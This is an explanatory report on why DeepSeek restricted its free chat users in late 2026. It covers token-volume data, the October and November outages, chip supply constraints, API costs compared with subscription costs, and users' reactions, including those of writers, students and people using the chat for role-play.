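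Most reports illustrate the demand with figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies and publishes weekly token counts. Three of the counts below come from Yicai's August article on DeepSeek's token volumes and its November article on the limits. The October count comes from China Newsweek's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (中国新闻周刊, 2026).

| Week in 2026 | Model | Tokens |
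| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 July to 2 August | V4 Flash | 7.22 trillion |
| Week of 14 September | V4.1 Flash | 15.8 trillion |
| 19 to 25 October | V4.1 Flash | 33.6 trillion |
| 9 to 15 November | V4.1 Flash, updated version | 59.2 trillion |

The count rose to 3.7 times its September level in eight weeks, or by about 18% a week. The last of these weeks ended on the day users first reported the limits. If DeepSeek's own traffic grew at a similar rate, servers with plenty of spare capacity in September could have been full by November.

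China Newsweek adds that the October count was 801% higher than a week earlier, which would put the earlier week at only 3.7 trillion tokens, far below the September figure. This is probably because OpenRouter lists the 17 October update as a separate model. Yicai calls the November leader "V4.1 Flash 1017", and the earlier week would have included only the first two days of that version. Most of the increase would then have come from developers switching from the previous version.

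### How little the counts reveal about DeepSeek's servers

OpenRouter measures how much developers use a model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so cloud companies also offer them on their own hardware. Press reports don't break down the 59.2 trillion tokens by host.

The counts also leave out much of the work DeepSeek's servers do, including the free chat service and all use by developers who buy from DeepSeek directly. OpenRouter isn't the only marketplace of its kind, either. Yicai reported that the programming tool OpenCode processed 8 trillion tokens of V4 Flash in one day at the start of August, 5 trillion of them in free trial use. The 8 trillion total was more than OpenRouter counted that whole week. OpenRouter's November count for DeepSeek's model comes to about 8.5 trillion tokens a day. Chinese AI services together handled more than 140 trillion a day by March, according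 to the country's data administration, cited in Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026).

More tokens don't mean proportionally more work, either. V4 Flash used 13 billion parameters for each token, whereas V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion for each input token. Between the first and last rows of the table, tokens rose to 8.2 times their earlier level, but the calculation needed for input would have risen only to about

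8.2 × 8/13 ≈ 5 times,

if the share of cached input stayed the same.

DeepSeek probably still handled a large part of the traffic because its prices were so low. The technology site Kuaikeji reported in *90万亿Token才花了92万美元 DeepSeek V4 Flash火到掉线* (快科技, 2026) that other Chinese platforms hosting V4 Flash charged ten times DeepSeek's price for cached input in August, and that often more than 90% of the input was cached. If 90% was cached and the price for uncached input was the same, a developer would have paid about 2.4 times as much for input on those platforms as on DeepSeek.

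According to the same article, users of DeepSeek's API began to see error 503, which means that a server is too busy to answer, in early August, and DeepSeek suggested that they switch to other providers. This is better evidence about DeepSeek's own machines, because a company with spare capacity would be unlikely to send paying customers to its competitors.

### WorkBuddy and the demand from office agents

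An agent uses more tokens than a chat because it divides the task into steps, calls tools, checks the results and rereads the growing context at each step. 21st Century Business Herald argued on 18 November that agents for office work explain much of the new demand, citing Tencent's WorkBuddy as its example.

According to QuestMobile, WorkBuddy had 32.35 million monthly users in September 2026, 647% more than a quarter earlier. They used it 836 million times that month, up 858%. It had handled 9 billion task requests between its launch in March and the end of October, and its token consumption had grown fiftyfold since its early days. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said WorkBuddy used far more tokens than Yuanbao, the company's chatbot. The newspaper also cites measurements by the American AI company Anthropic, in which a typical agent task used about four times as many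 tokens as an ordinary chat, and a task for several cooperating agents used about 15 times as many. On OpenRouter, agents account for 80% of all tokens.

These figures show convincingly that people are using agents much more, but not how much of this work reached DeepSeek. The newspaper does not say what share of WorkBuddy's tasks use a DeepSeek model, and it explains that office agents usually run on copies of the model hosted by cloud companies. Its argument therefore depends on its claim that these companies "often" pass requests to DeepSeek's API when their own copies are at capacity, but it gives no source or volume for this overflow.

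Its evidence is that WorkBuddy and Yuanbao also broke down during several of DeepSeek's outages. This suggests that Tencent's products sent some requests to DeepSeek, since copies of DeepSeek's models on Tencent's hardware should have kept running. But people who couldn't reach DeepSeek may also have switched to Yuanbao and overloaded it. Agents are a plausible cause of the growth in DeepSeek's paid traffic, and the OpenRouter share supports this, but WorkBuddy's contribution is a guess.

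### The outages of 15 October and 7 November

On Thursday 15 October, DeepSeek's service failed from 8:11 to 13:04 Beijing time. Free users saw a message that the server was temporarily unavailable, and the APIs for V4.1 Flash and the larger V4 Pro also failed. The outage covered the entire morning period when DeepSeek charges API customers double.

DeepSeek apologised that afternoon and refunded what API customers had spent from 8 to 14 October. In its notice, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn published in *DeepSeek发布补偿通知* (华尔街见闻, 2026), DeepSeek promised to remove "single-point dependencies", components whose failure can stop everything that relies on them. The notice did not mention a shortage of capacity, and Liu Xiaojie notes in *宕机近5小时，DeepSeek发放补偿，有人领到上千元* (刘晓洁, 2026), an article for Yicai, that it gave no cause.

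Others offered several explanations. In China News Jingwei's *崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？* (中新经纬, 2026), an employee of another model company suspected the system that distributes requests among servers, specifically a gateway at one of DeepSeek's cloud partners, reasoning that DeepSeek would have fixed its own bug faster. The article also quotes guesses about overload and a configuration error, and reports that "DeepSeek" replied in the chat window that its servers could not cope with so many users. That reply was a plausible answer generated by the chatbot, so it is no evidence about the servers, though one technician cited in the article took it into account.

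ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek午间已修复，崩溃时长近5小时* (凤凰网科技, 2026) was more careful and concluded that nobody could tell from the public record whether a lack of capacity was to blame. A cloud executive in The Paper's *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (澎湃新闻, 2026) blamed both capacity and operations. In the executive's view, extremely tight capacity was the underlying cause, but a well-run service can limit incoming requests before it fails, and DeepSeek's procedures for testing, gradual updates and rollback seemed incomplete. DeepSeek has few people for this work. Someone close to the company told the STAR Market Daily that at one time only two people maintained the app, as the newspaper reported in *DeepSeek，新账号现身* (科创板日报, 2026).

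Tight capacity can also prolong an outage that something else caused. The analyst Tian Feng told The Paper that a restarted service has to load the model again and let users back gradually. If the outage also damaged the cache, more requests need a full prefill while users are retrying. If, for example, 90% of input normally comes from the cache, servers with an empty cache have to process ten times as much input for the same requests. A company without many spare GPUs takes longer to get through this phase and may have to keep users waiting.

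The outage of Saturday 7 November was much smaller. It began at 15:11 and affected the chat, its search function and both APIs. *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (outages.live, 2026), which copies updates from DeepSeek's status page, shows that DeepSeek reported a fix one minute later. DeepSeek was still monitoring the result when National Business Daily published *DeepSeek网页及API部分中断* (每日经济新闻, 2026) at 15:48. 21st Century Business Herald calls the 7 November outage another large-scale global outage, which is fair for the number of services affected but misleading about its seriousness. An outage on Tuesday 3 November affected the chat and both APIs for 110 minutes.

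The newspaper also calls the 15 October outage the longest global one since DeepSeek's founding. Free users had a longer outage in March, when the chat service failed on the evening of the 29th, came back briefly around midnight and then stayed down until 10:33 a.m. on the 30th. IsDown's *DeepSeek Outage History* lists only the web and app chat as affected in March, so both accounts can be true if "global" means that the API failed too.

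Not all of DeepSeek's outages began in its busiest hours, so the evidence that they came simply from too many users is mixed. The outage of 3 November began at 16:58 on a working day, within the afternoon peak. But the long outage in October began before the morning peak, and the one on 7 November fell on a Saturday, which DeepSeek treats as off-peak all day.

### Five, eight or ten incidents since October

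Reporters using the same status page counted five, eight and ten incidents since the start of October. China Newsweek, writing on 6 November, counted eight, with two on 12 October and one each on 2, 8, 15, 20 and 27 October and 3 November. Southern Metropolis Daily, writing ten days later, counted the same eight and two more, on 7 and 15 November.

On 17 November, Yicai reported "at least five" partial outages and service errors. This count probably leaves out milder problems, because DeepSeek distinguishes partial outages from degraded performance, in which replies are slow and some requests fail. Descriptions in the press and on outages.live identify five incidents of the kinds Yicai counted: four partial outages, on 12 and 15 October and on 3 and 7 November, and an error in the search service on 20 October. The severity of some other incidents is unknown, so the matching totals don't prove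 that Yicai left out the milder ones.

The "ten" in several articles from October and early November, including ifeng Tech's report on the outage of 3 November, is a different figure. It refers to at least ten large faults since the beginning of the year. The total for the year, including small faults, was 44 on 15 October according to the STAR Market Daily and 57 by 18 November according to 21st Century Business Herald. These two totals can't come from the same method, because they differ by 13, while Southern Metropolis Daily lists five incidents for the period between them.

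The number of incidents is a poor measure of strain. The nine incidents that outages.live recorded up to 7 November had a median length of 15 minutes, and some affected only the search tool. China Newsweek puts the availability of the V4.1 Flash API from August to October at 99.46%, or about 12 hours of downtime, of which the outage of 15 October could account for almost five. Caixin's *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出* (财新网, 2026) counted 13 faults between the start of September and 15 October, mostly degraded performance. Overloaded servers would be expected to produce slow replies and failed requests, so these milder incidents fit a shortage better than the major outages do, though software faults can cause them too.

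### Earlier signs of a shortage

DeepSeek had also run short of capacity in February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous. According to Chaping, it stopped API customers from adding money to their accounts because its servers were overstretched. Those customers could not buy more use, and neither can free users who ask for a subscription today.

In August 2026 DeepSeek introduced peak pricing for the API, which now applies for 35 hours a week. A company can't store unused computing time for later, so the same chips can handle more work if developers move some tasks out of the busiest hours. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more sensibly and make the service more stable. Peak pricing also brings in money, so on its own it would be weak evidence of a shortage.

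In The Paper, Tian pointed to another sign of the shortage. While developers tested V4.1 Flash before its release in September, each account could have only 20 requests in progress at once. Companies often restrict test versions, but together with the August error messages, the limit suggests that DeepSeek had little room for extra traffic.

The most direct evidence is DeepSeek's own explanation of the price of V4 Pro. The company said a shortage of high-end computing capacity limited how many requests the model could handle, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once new Huawei systems arrived in large numbers. The trade publication CBINews relays this statement in *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (电脑商情在线, 2026). DeepSeek made it at least two months before it had to explain its limits on free users.

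### Nvidia, Huawei and the data centre in Ulanqab

US export controls prevent DeepSeek from adding capacity by buying Nvidia's best chips. The technology publication The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had nevertheless used smuggled Nvidia chips to develop a model. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes how the chips passed inspection in data centres abroad before being dismantled and shipped to China. Even if the report is true, a company can't plan the growth of a public service around smuggled chips.

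The main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. In early September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. In November DeepSeek lacked capacity for inference, which means running finished models for users. According to TechNode's summary, it intends to use the Ascend chips for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them.

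Huawei's 950DT chips will arrive too late to explain or relieve the present shortage, since they were due only in the fourth quarter of 2026. A lack of advanced memory and other parts limits Huawei's output this year to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei has other customers to supply, so DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill, according to Kuaikeji's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (快科技, 2026).

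The data centre in Ulanqab isn't ready either. It could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Its planned power supply is about one gigawatt, and the 160,000 chips would need only part of that. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

DeepSeek also helped create the competition for these chips. After it released V4 in April, in a version that runs on Huawei hardware, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders for the related 950PR chip, as Reuters reported in *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PR chips this year, but the Vietnamese site index.vn wrote that this would not meet demand, because US controls also cover the machines that make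 advanced chips. The controls therefore limit DeepSeek's chip supply both by keeping Nvidia's chips out of China and by slowing Huawei's production.

### Why 155 billion yuan did not help at once

DeepSeek was not short of money. It raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in mid-2026, including 20 billion from Liang Wenfeng, according to Chaping. In October it raised another 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. Investors expect most of the second round to be spent on computing infrastructure, Yicai reports.

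The limits appeared only about a month after the second round. To turn the money into capacity, DeepSeek has to order chips and wait for Huawei to make them, build a data centre and connect it to the grid, and adapt its software to the new hardware. It had begun adapting the software. On 30 September it published software for Ascend chips, and it was working with Huawei on a system that links 128 of them, according to the STAR Market Daily. More money can speed up construction, but DeepSeek would still have to wait for Huawei's suppliers to make the memory.

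DeepSeek could rent servers in the meantime, and the remark about a cloud partner's gateway suggests that it already does, but Chinese cloud companies were short of capacity too. *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (Caixin, 2026) reported in April that cloud providers and model developers were restricting access and raising prices because demand had outgrown the supply of chips. The article's AI-generated digest gives examples: Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic package for programmers, Tencent Cloud and Baidu set periodic quotas, and the model company Zhipu cut sales of its programming package to 20% of the previous level. It also lists repeated restrictions on users of Doubao and Kimi.

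This is the best independent support for DeepSeek's reason, because it doesn't depend on anything DeepSeek has published. However, it describes the market seven months before the limits, and new chips reached China during those months. The shortage probably hadn't ended, though, given the supply problems Kuaikeji described in September.

### Capacity and priorities

DeepSeek very probably lacked capacity, as it told its users. Its earlier statement about V4 Pro, the overload errors in August, the shortage across China and the growth on OpenRouter all support this. DeepSeek still had to choose whose use to limit, and it restricted free users while leaving its API customers' terms unchanged.

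DeepSeek was encouraging paid use at the time. On 13 November, two days before the first reports of the limits, it opened the app's web search, file reading and voice functions to developers through the API, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. It had also lowered its API prices after raising them in August. It would have done neither if it had simply wanted to reduce the load on its servers. DeepSeek may have wanted to protect paid traffic for more than the revenue, as it was preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and hoped to apply as early as the end of 2026.

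How much limits on free users could save depends on how heavily those people use the service. The free chat's 130 million monthly users would each have to use about 455,000 tokens a week to match the 59.2 trillion that OpenRouter counted in a week. Lin, the hypothetical user who asks 60 short questions a day, would use only 252,000. Most people surely use less than that, so free users' ordinary questions are probably a smaller load than the paid traffic.

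A small share of users with very long conversations could change this. If 1% of the 130 million each sent 20 messages a day in a conversation of 120,000 tokens, as Mei did in the same example, they alone would use about 23 trillion tokens a week. Most of these would be cached tokens, which take little computing to process, but the total shows why DeepSeek might restrict long conversations first.

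A shortage may also not fully explain why the inactivity limit seems to apply at all hours. DeepSeek's peak prices imply that its servers are under most pressure for 35 of the 168 hours in a week. Returning to an old conversation at three on a Sunday morning adds nothing to that peak, but no report describes blocked conversations reopening at night. DeepSeek may have wanted a simple rule, or developers may have moved so much work to the cheaper hours that the servers are busy then as well. DeepSeek could also be using the quiet hours to train new models.

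There is little evidence that DeepSeek moved chips from the chat service to training in November. Industry observers told Yicai that the company may have to choose between training, the paid API and free chat, and Liang has told investors that a shortage of computing capacity is holding his researchers back. Neither statement shows that such a move took place. DeepSeek's preference for paying customers is much better documented, because anyone can see which service it restricted.

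## Why users could not pay for more in the app

DeepSeek sold no subscription or extra messages for its free chat service, so a user who reached the daily quota could only wait, switch to another company's app or move to the API. *梁文锋“量化”聊天*, an article by the technology publication Zimubang (字母榜, 2026), describes a Reddit user who normally sent DeepSeek about 100 messages a day and was willing to buy a membership. Once the limits began, the service blocked this user for almost 24 hours after 20 messages.

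This is a single complaint, but a wait of almost 24 hours is more consistent with a quota that resets a day after the user reaches it than with one that resets at midnight.

### Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors

Months before the limits, Liang Wenfeng told investors at a meeting why DeepSeek had not tried to make money from the chat. His goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yicai reports that he put this goal ahead of short-term growth or revenue. He also said that computing power was still the biggest problem in AI, and that his team knew how to train its models but lacked the capacity.

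Yicai dates the meeting to July 2026 and Zimubang to May. They are probably describing the same one, since in both accounts Liang compares today's business opportunities to sesame seeds that are not worth a detour. The meeting was closed, so his remarks are known only through press reports.

Zimubang quotes him calling free users a "pure cost" for now. He said he didn't know what use they were, but that they might be useful later. He also said DeepSeek had at one point not wanted to maintain a consumer service at all, but the users would not leave.

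These remarks explain fairly well why DeepSeek had no subscription ready in November, but they don't show that Liang had considered one and rejected it. A subscription would also have added little to DeepSeek's revenue. If 1% of the 130 million monthly users paid 20 yuan a month, the company would earn 312 million yuan a year, or about 47 million dollars, which is less than 5% of its annualized revenue.

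### Moving to the API step by step

On 13 November DeepSeek released chat-demo, a simple chat program meant to show developers how to use the app functions that the company opened through the API that day. ifeng Tech reported that developers could now copy the whole DeepSeek app, and that chat-demo could import old conversations.

ifanr turned this into a guide for ordinary users, first published on 17 November. The republished version describes these steps:

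1. In the settings of the DeepSeek app, the user opens "data management" and exports all conversations. The app provides a link, and opening it in a browser downloads a ZIP file.
2. The user logs in to DeepSeek's platform for developers with a phone number or WeChat account and adds credit through WeChat Pay or Alipay.
3. On the same platform, the user creates an API key, a secret string of characters that lets a program spend the account's credit. The platform shows each key only once, but the user can always create another.
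4. The user opens chat-demo in a browser and enters the key. On a phone, they can add the page to the home screen, where it looks much like the app.
5. In chat-demo's settings, the user imports the ZIP file. This overwrites all conversations already in chat-demo, so anyone who has used it before should make a backup first.

People with a computer can instead use DeepSeek Harness, the company's program for AI agents. According to a guide by ifeng Tech, a preview version released on 13 November added an experimental function for importing conversations from the app.

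Zimubang thinks chat-demo became a "paid version" of DeepSeek by accident. That may be true of the program as a whole, but developers who only want to build their own apps have little need to import their private chats. DeepSeek released two ways to import them on the same day, and two days later its notices advised users to export their history. DeepSeek may well have expected some users to move to chat-demo.

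### What a light and a heavy user would pay

When ifanr tested the API in mid-November, DeepSeek still charged its September prices. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) lists the off-peak prices per million tokens as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for other input and 4 yuan for output. Each web search costs another 0.005 yuan.

Suppose a light user asks ten questions a day for 30 days, each in a new conversation. Eight are simple, with 100 tokens of input and 500 of output, and cost

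100 × 1/1,000,000 + 500 × 4/1,000,000 = 0.0021 yuan

each. The other two need the web. ifanr's question about laptops is a real example of this kind: at peak prices it cost about 0.17 yuan, including 0.08 yuan for 16 searches. If the search fee stays the same all day, the off-peak cost is about 0.125 yuan. The month comes to about 8 yuan, and the 60 questions with web search account for almost all of it.

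The heavy user sends 100 messages a day, like the person on Reddit. With messages and replies of the same length as before, a conversation grows by 60,000 tokens a day. If this user starts a new one every ten days, the model has to read an average of about 300,000 tokens of history for each message. When the history is in the cache, a message costs

300,000 × 0.02/1,000,000 + 0.0021 = 0.0081 yuan,

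and 3,000 messages cost about 24 yuan.

| User | Monthly cost, all off-peak | Monthly cost, all at peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 8 yuan | 11 yuan |
| Heavy, history always cached | 24 yuan | 49 yuan |
| Heavy, cache lost every night | 32 yuan | 65 yuan |

Most people would pay something between the amounts in the two columns, and someone who chats only in the evening would always pay off-peak prices. The estimate for the heavy user depends mainly on the cache. If none of the history came from the cache, the off-peak bill would be about 906 yuan. Adding 4,500 tokens of reasoning before each reply would raise the bill from 24 to 78 yuan.

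Users on Reddit advised one another to start with $2 of credit. At the dollar prices in DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, $2 would last the heavy user about 16 days if the history stayed in the cache.

The API can cost much more if people use it for agents. ifanr gave the laptop question to Harness at the highest reasoning setting, and the platform charged 4.92 yuan for one report. A user who did this every day would spend almost 150 yuan a month, three times what the heavy user pays for 3,000 messages at peak prices.

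### What remains difficult for ordinary users

Yicai considers the API more complicated than the app because users must handle separate billing, interface calls and third-party tools. API users also take over several jobs that DeepSeek does for app users, which is probably harder than following the setup steps.

The most important task is looking after the conversations. DeepSeek stores the app's chats on its own servers, so they appear on every device where the user logs in. chat-demo keeps them in the browser, and anyone who clears the browser's data loses them. Users who start a chat on a phone and want to continue it on a computer have to export the history and import it there, or set up online storage. ifanr had a programming agent write a version that syncs through a Chinese cloud drive. This works, but it is not realistic for someone who has just learned what an API is.

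Users also have to protect the key, because anyone who gets it can spend their credit. They can lose only their balance, which is a good reason to add only small amounts. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* also recommends topping up according to actual use, since prices may change.

The cost of using the API is also hard to predict. A subscriber knows the price in advance, whereas an API user pays more for the same question if the conversation is long, its earlier text is no longer cached, or the model searches the web 16 times.

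DeepSeek's app never kept a personal profile of its users, so they don't lose one by moving. After 171 conversations, ifanr asked the app for its impression of the user, and the model replied that it could access only the current conversation.

People who only want to take an old conversation elsewhere have a simpler option. ifeng Tech describes DeepShare, a browser extension that lets users select parts of their exported history and save them as a text file for any chatbot. The new model still has to read the file from the beginning and may not accept all of it. One Reddit user had to compress a long history piece by piece using another model. ifeng Tech also advises users to save attached PDFs and images separately, and to check whether a tool uploads their private chats to someone else's server.

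### The arguments about a subscription

Many users asked for a monthly, quarterly or annual plan. Chaping estimated that about one in ten of the people who left negative reviews did so. The case for a plan is that heavy users would pay for the capacity they use, and a price would help DeepSeek decide who gets it. A quota blocks a student finishing a thesis at the same point as someone passing the time, though the student may need the next message far more and would probably pay for it if given the option.

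Chaping objects that a flat fee attracts the customers who cost more than they pay. It cites OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who said in January 2025 that ChatGPT Pro was losing money at 200 dollars a month because people used it more than expected. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to its chatbot Claude. Chaping also mentions a customer on a 200-dollar plan who used 11 billion tokens, worth about 35,000 dollars at API prices.

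These cases are good evidence against selling unlimited use for a fixed price, but weaker evidence against subscriptions in general, because both companies kept theirs. The weekly limits evidently did not ruin Claude's business. Xiaguang AI Lab cites an estimate that Claude's web subscriptions bring in about 3.05 billion dollars in 2026, more than those of any other product in the sample.

DeepSeek's prices also change the calculation. In ifanr's agent test, 99% of the tokens came from the cache, and a million tokens cost about 0.083 yuan at peak prices. With the same mix, 11 billion tokens would cost

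11,000 × 0.083 ≈ 917 yuan

if the price per million is not rounded first, or about 138 dollars. Even this extreme customer would therefore use less than 200 dollars' worth of DeepSeek's API. A Chinese plan would have to be much cheaper than 200 dollars, of course, and at 68 yuan a month DeepSeek would lose money on such a customer. But 11 billion tokens is about 12 times what the heavy user in the example needs in a month. DeepSeek could sell a plan for chat alone, with a limit high enough for that user, and keep agents on the API.

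Chaping expects that paying users would complain even more about limits. Some surely would, but someone limited to 20 messages might well be happy to pay for 100, even with a limit of 150.

Another argument is that DeepSeek lacks computing capacity and cannot turn subscribers' money into chips. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, is a good test of this argument. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers days after releasing its K3 model, because demand had come close to its capacity within 48 hours. *Chinese AI model Kimi K3 halts new signups amid skyrocketing demand* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that nothing changed for existing subscribers and that Moonshot planned to admit new ones in batches as it added capacity.

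Chaping is right on this point, because people were offering Moonshot money that it could not immediately use to serve them. But the pause also shows that a company can offer subscriptions during a shortage by selling only as many as it can serve. If DeepSeek had done this, some users would still have been unable to subscribe, but subscribers would have had a more dependable service.

A subscription could also have made the shortage worse by encouraging people to use more. If only 0.1% of DeepSeek's monthly users had bought one and behaved like the heavy user, they would have used about 27 trillion tokens a week. That is almost half of what OpenRouter counted for V4.1 Flash in the week before the limits, although nearly all of it would have been cached input, which takes little computing power. DeepSeek would have had to limit sales or set the price high enough to keep demand down.

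None of this explains why the app doesn't let people pay by the token. DeepSeek already sells people as much use as they want through the API, so the shortage alone cannot be the reason. Charging by the token would also avoid the losses that Chaping warns about. Most likely, DeepSeek had never given the consumer app much priority and had few people to work on it. The API's inconvenience may help the company while capacity is short, because it keeps most free users from following the heaviest users there, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek intended this.

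### Signs of a paid plan

IT Home reported that the quota management code developers found on DeepSeek's website on 14 November also referred to a "Coding Plan". Some users guessed that DeepSeek would introduce its first paid plan for consumers together with V4.1 Pro, a larger model that DeepSeek (2026) had said in September was coming. The company had not announced a price, level of service or date.

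The message in the code and the notice users saw a day later both contain the words 使用额度已达上限 ("the usage quota has reached its limit"). This match makes it more likely that the code was in real use, but it reveals little about the plan. Companies often put text for unfinished features into their code and later change or abandon those features. The plan's name also suggests a package for programmers, like those other Chinese companies sell, which might not include more messages in the ordinary chat.

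In October, DeepSeek merged the team behind Harness, which individuals already pay for by the token, with the teams responsible for the website, the app and the developer platform. Cui Tianyi, who previously ran Harness, leads the new product department. The department could build a paid chat service more easily than separate teams could, though DeepSeek may have created it for other reasons.

The price display that appeared in the chat in late November (on the 26th, according to Zimubang) led to more speculation. Zhou cites industry insiders who see it as a way to accustom users to the idea that each reply has a price. It is a stronger sign than the "Coding Plan" text because users can see it. But the display would also be useful if the chat stayed free, since it shows people which habits use the most capacity.

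DeepSeek is not known to have announced any paid plan for the chat by early December 2026.

### Limits in other companies' chat services

DeepSeek's main Chinese competitors already let people pay for more. Doubao introduced a professional version in June 2026 for 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month, and Qwen followed in August with an office assistant for 19, 49 or 128 yuan, according to Xiaguang AI Lab. Each price comes with a different allowance, so paying customers can run out too. At the API prices above, the heavy user would pay more than for Qwen's cheapest plan, but in most cases less than for Doubao's. The plans cover different functions, so this comparison is only of price.

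Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI has loosened its limits on free users, who have been able to send unlimited text messages in ChatGPT since the week of 10 August 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI still limits file uploads, image generation, voice and several other functions, and doesn't publish the exact limits.

The free version of ChatGPT uses only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its family, and OpenAI shows advertisements below some replies. Free users also get a smaller context than subscribers. This probably affects the cost most, because it limits how much old text the model has to read for each new message. A novelist with 500,000 characters of chapters and notes could send ChatGPT any number of messages, but the free model might not be able to read the whole story at once. DeepSeek's free users get a model with a context of a million tokens and no advertisements, but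 they can't use it for as long as they like.

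## How users reacted

The limits most hurt people who kept one conversation going for weeks or months and relied on the model to reread it. People who asked a few unrelated questions a day lost little when an old conversation closed, and could usually ask their next question in a new one.

### Writers, students and people with records

The novelists who complained had often stopped writing for only a few days. When they came back, according to Chaping, they could no longer continue the conversation that held their story and character notes. A story of 500,000 characters, or roughly 300,000 tokens, fits easily into the model's context, so the model could compare a new chapter with the first one. Pasting a story of that length into a new conversation takes at least 13 messages, which may use up much of the daily quota. The only user known to have counted was blocked after 20 messages.

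Students had trouble with both old and current conversations. Some had collected reading for the postgraduate entrance exam, usually held in late December. Others lost access while revising a thesis, as the games industry publication Youxi Putao (游戏葡萄, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek一夜间让大量用户失恋，背后是游戏行业的富贵？*. A student in the middle of revising has more likely reached the daily quota than the inactivity limit. In that case the conversation should work again the next day, which is too late if the thesis is due that evening.

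Uploading the thesis may not help. When Zhidx uploaded a 430-page share prospectus as a test, DeepSeek displayed a notice that the model could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens, and it actually read ten pages. If the same limit applies to every file, the model reads only about 17,000 Chinese characters of an upload, less than half of what a user can paste into one message, so a student with a 30,000-character thesis would do better to paste it.

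Chaping also mentions people who kept medical case data or business templates in the app. They used conversations to store records that they may not open for weeks. Users can still read the blocked records, as Youxi Putao confirms, but they can't ask the model to compare this month's test results with last spring's.

### Role-play and companionship

The most emotional complaints came from people who had long role-plays or relationships with a character played by the model. These users typically start by pasting in a description of the character, a novel or the rules of an invented world. The model then uses everything that happens as context for its next reply, so after a few months the character's manner depends on thousands of earlier messages as well as the original description.

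Youxi Putao compares conversations with the model to commercial romance games, which have better art and voice acting but a fixed plot. A game may have the player eat a spicy meal with her favourite character even if she never eats spicy food. With the model, her real tastes and the events of her day can become part of the story.

In a new conversation, the character no longer remembers any of this. Chaping likens it to a lover with amnesia, and quotes a user who wrote that being cheated on had hurt less. Another user described a feeling like heartbreak. It's understandable that people were upset to lose something they had spent months on and returned to for comfort, though some of these posts may exaggerate.

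Many of these users were still active. Zhidx points out that they often run several stories in separate conversations, so a person who opens the app every day may still leave one story alone for more than a week. There is also a small trade in ready-made scripts and character settings for such games, so the limits could cost some people income, although nobody has reported losses.

Moving to the API restores only part of the experience. According to Youxi Putao, people who paste their original prompt into a program connected to the API have trouble getting the familiar voice back. One reason is that the model lacks their shared history, which users can fix by importing the whole conversation. The other reason is harder to fix. After DeepSeek opened the app's functions to developers, users noticed that the website also gives the model details such as the date and the user's city with each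 turn. Youxi Putao thinks this makes the replies warmer and more natural, so the same model with the same history could sound different through the API.

### The reviews in Apple's Chinese app store

Chaping collected rating data from Apple's Chinese app store and counted the new one-star and five-star reviews of DeepSeek's app.

| Period | One-star | Five-star | One-star share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
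| Four days after the limits began | 1,042 | 1,136 | 48% |
| Under 12 hours on 17 November | 203 | 196 | 51% |

On these numbers, the two camps were almost equal in size. Like Chaping, we found this surprising after headlines about a flood of bad reviews. Chaping describes people giving five stars specifically to answer the one-star reviews, so the page read like a game in which players took turns.

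But without figures for the week before, nobody can tell how many of the 2,178 reviews were about the limits. An app with over a hundred million users gets some five-star reviews every week from people who like it, and some one-star reviews from people who couldn't log in. There is a small hint that both kinds were about the limits in the figures for 17 November, when one-star reviews came in at least 1.5 times as fast as the four-day average and five-star reviews at least 1.3 times as fast. Routine praise wouldn't be expected to increase on the same day as the complaints, though people may write more reviews at some hours than at others.

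The reviewers were self-selected, and some posted to outvote the other side. They make up fewer than two in 100,000 of the app's monthly users. The count covers one app store, omits reviews with two to four stars, and comes from a single outlet that openly sided with DeepSeek. It is good evidence that the company had many active defenders, but it can't show what most users thought.

Chaping estimated that one in ten negative reviews asked for a paid plan, which would be about 100 people if the estimate covers the same four days. Chaping doesn't explain in the article how it sorted the reviews, and some users who complained without mentioning payment may also be willing to pay.

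On 17 November, DeepSeek's app had a rating of 2.6 in Xiaomi's app store, and 6,360 of its approximately 13,000 reviews there were negative, according to Zhengzai News (正在新闻, 2026) in *DeepSeek限额后差评激增*. Its rating in Apple's store was 3.8 that day. The Xiaomi figures cover the app's whole time in the store, so they include complaints from long before the limits. The article's headline refers to a surge in negative reviews, but the article gives no earlier number for comparison.

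Zhengzai News also read the negative reviews from the previous 24 hours and found that some of the reviewers welcomed the limits. If it sorted the reviews correctly, a low rating doesn't always mean that the reviewer opposed the limits.

### What critics and defenders argued

Critics complained about both the limits and how they learned of them. People opened the app and found a months-old conversation blocked, or saw the quota notice mid-chat. One reviewer wrote that the servers were "busy" after less than two lines. Yicai reports that the opaque rules angered users. Those with long conversations had a further grievance because they lost the use of work they had done under the old rules.

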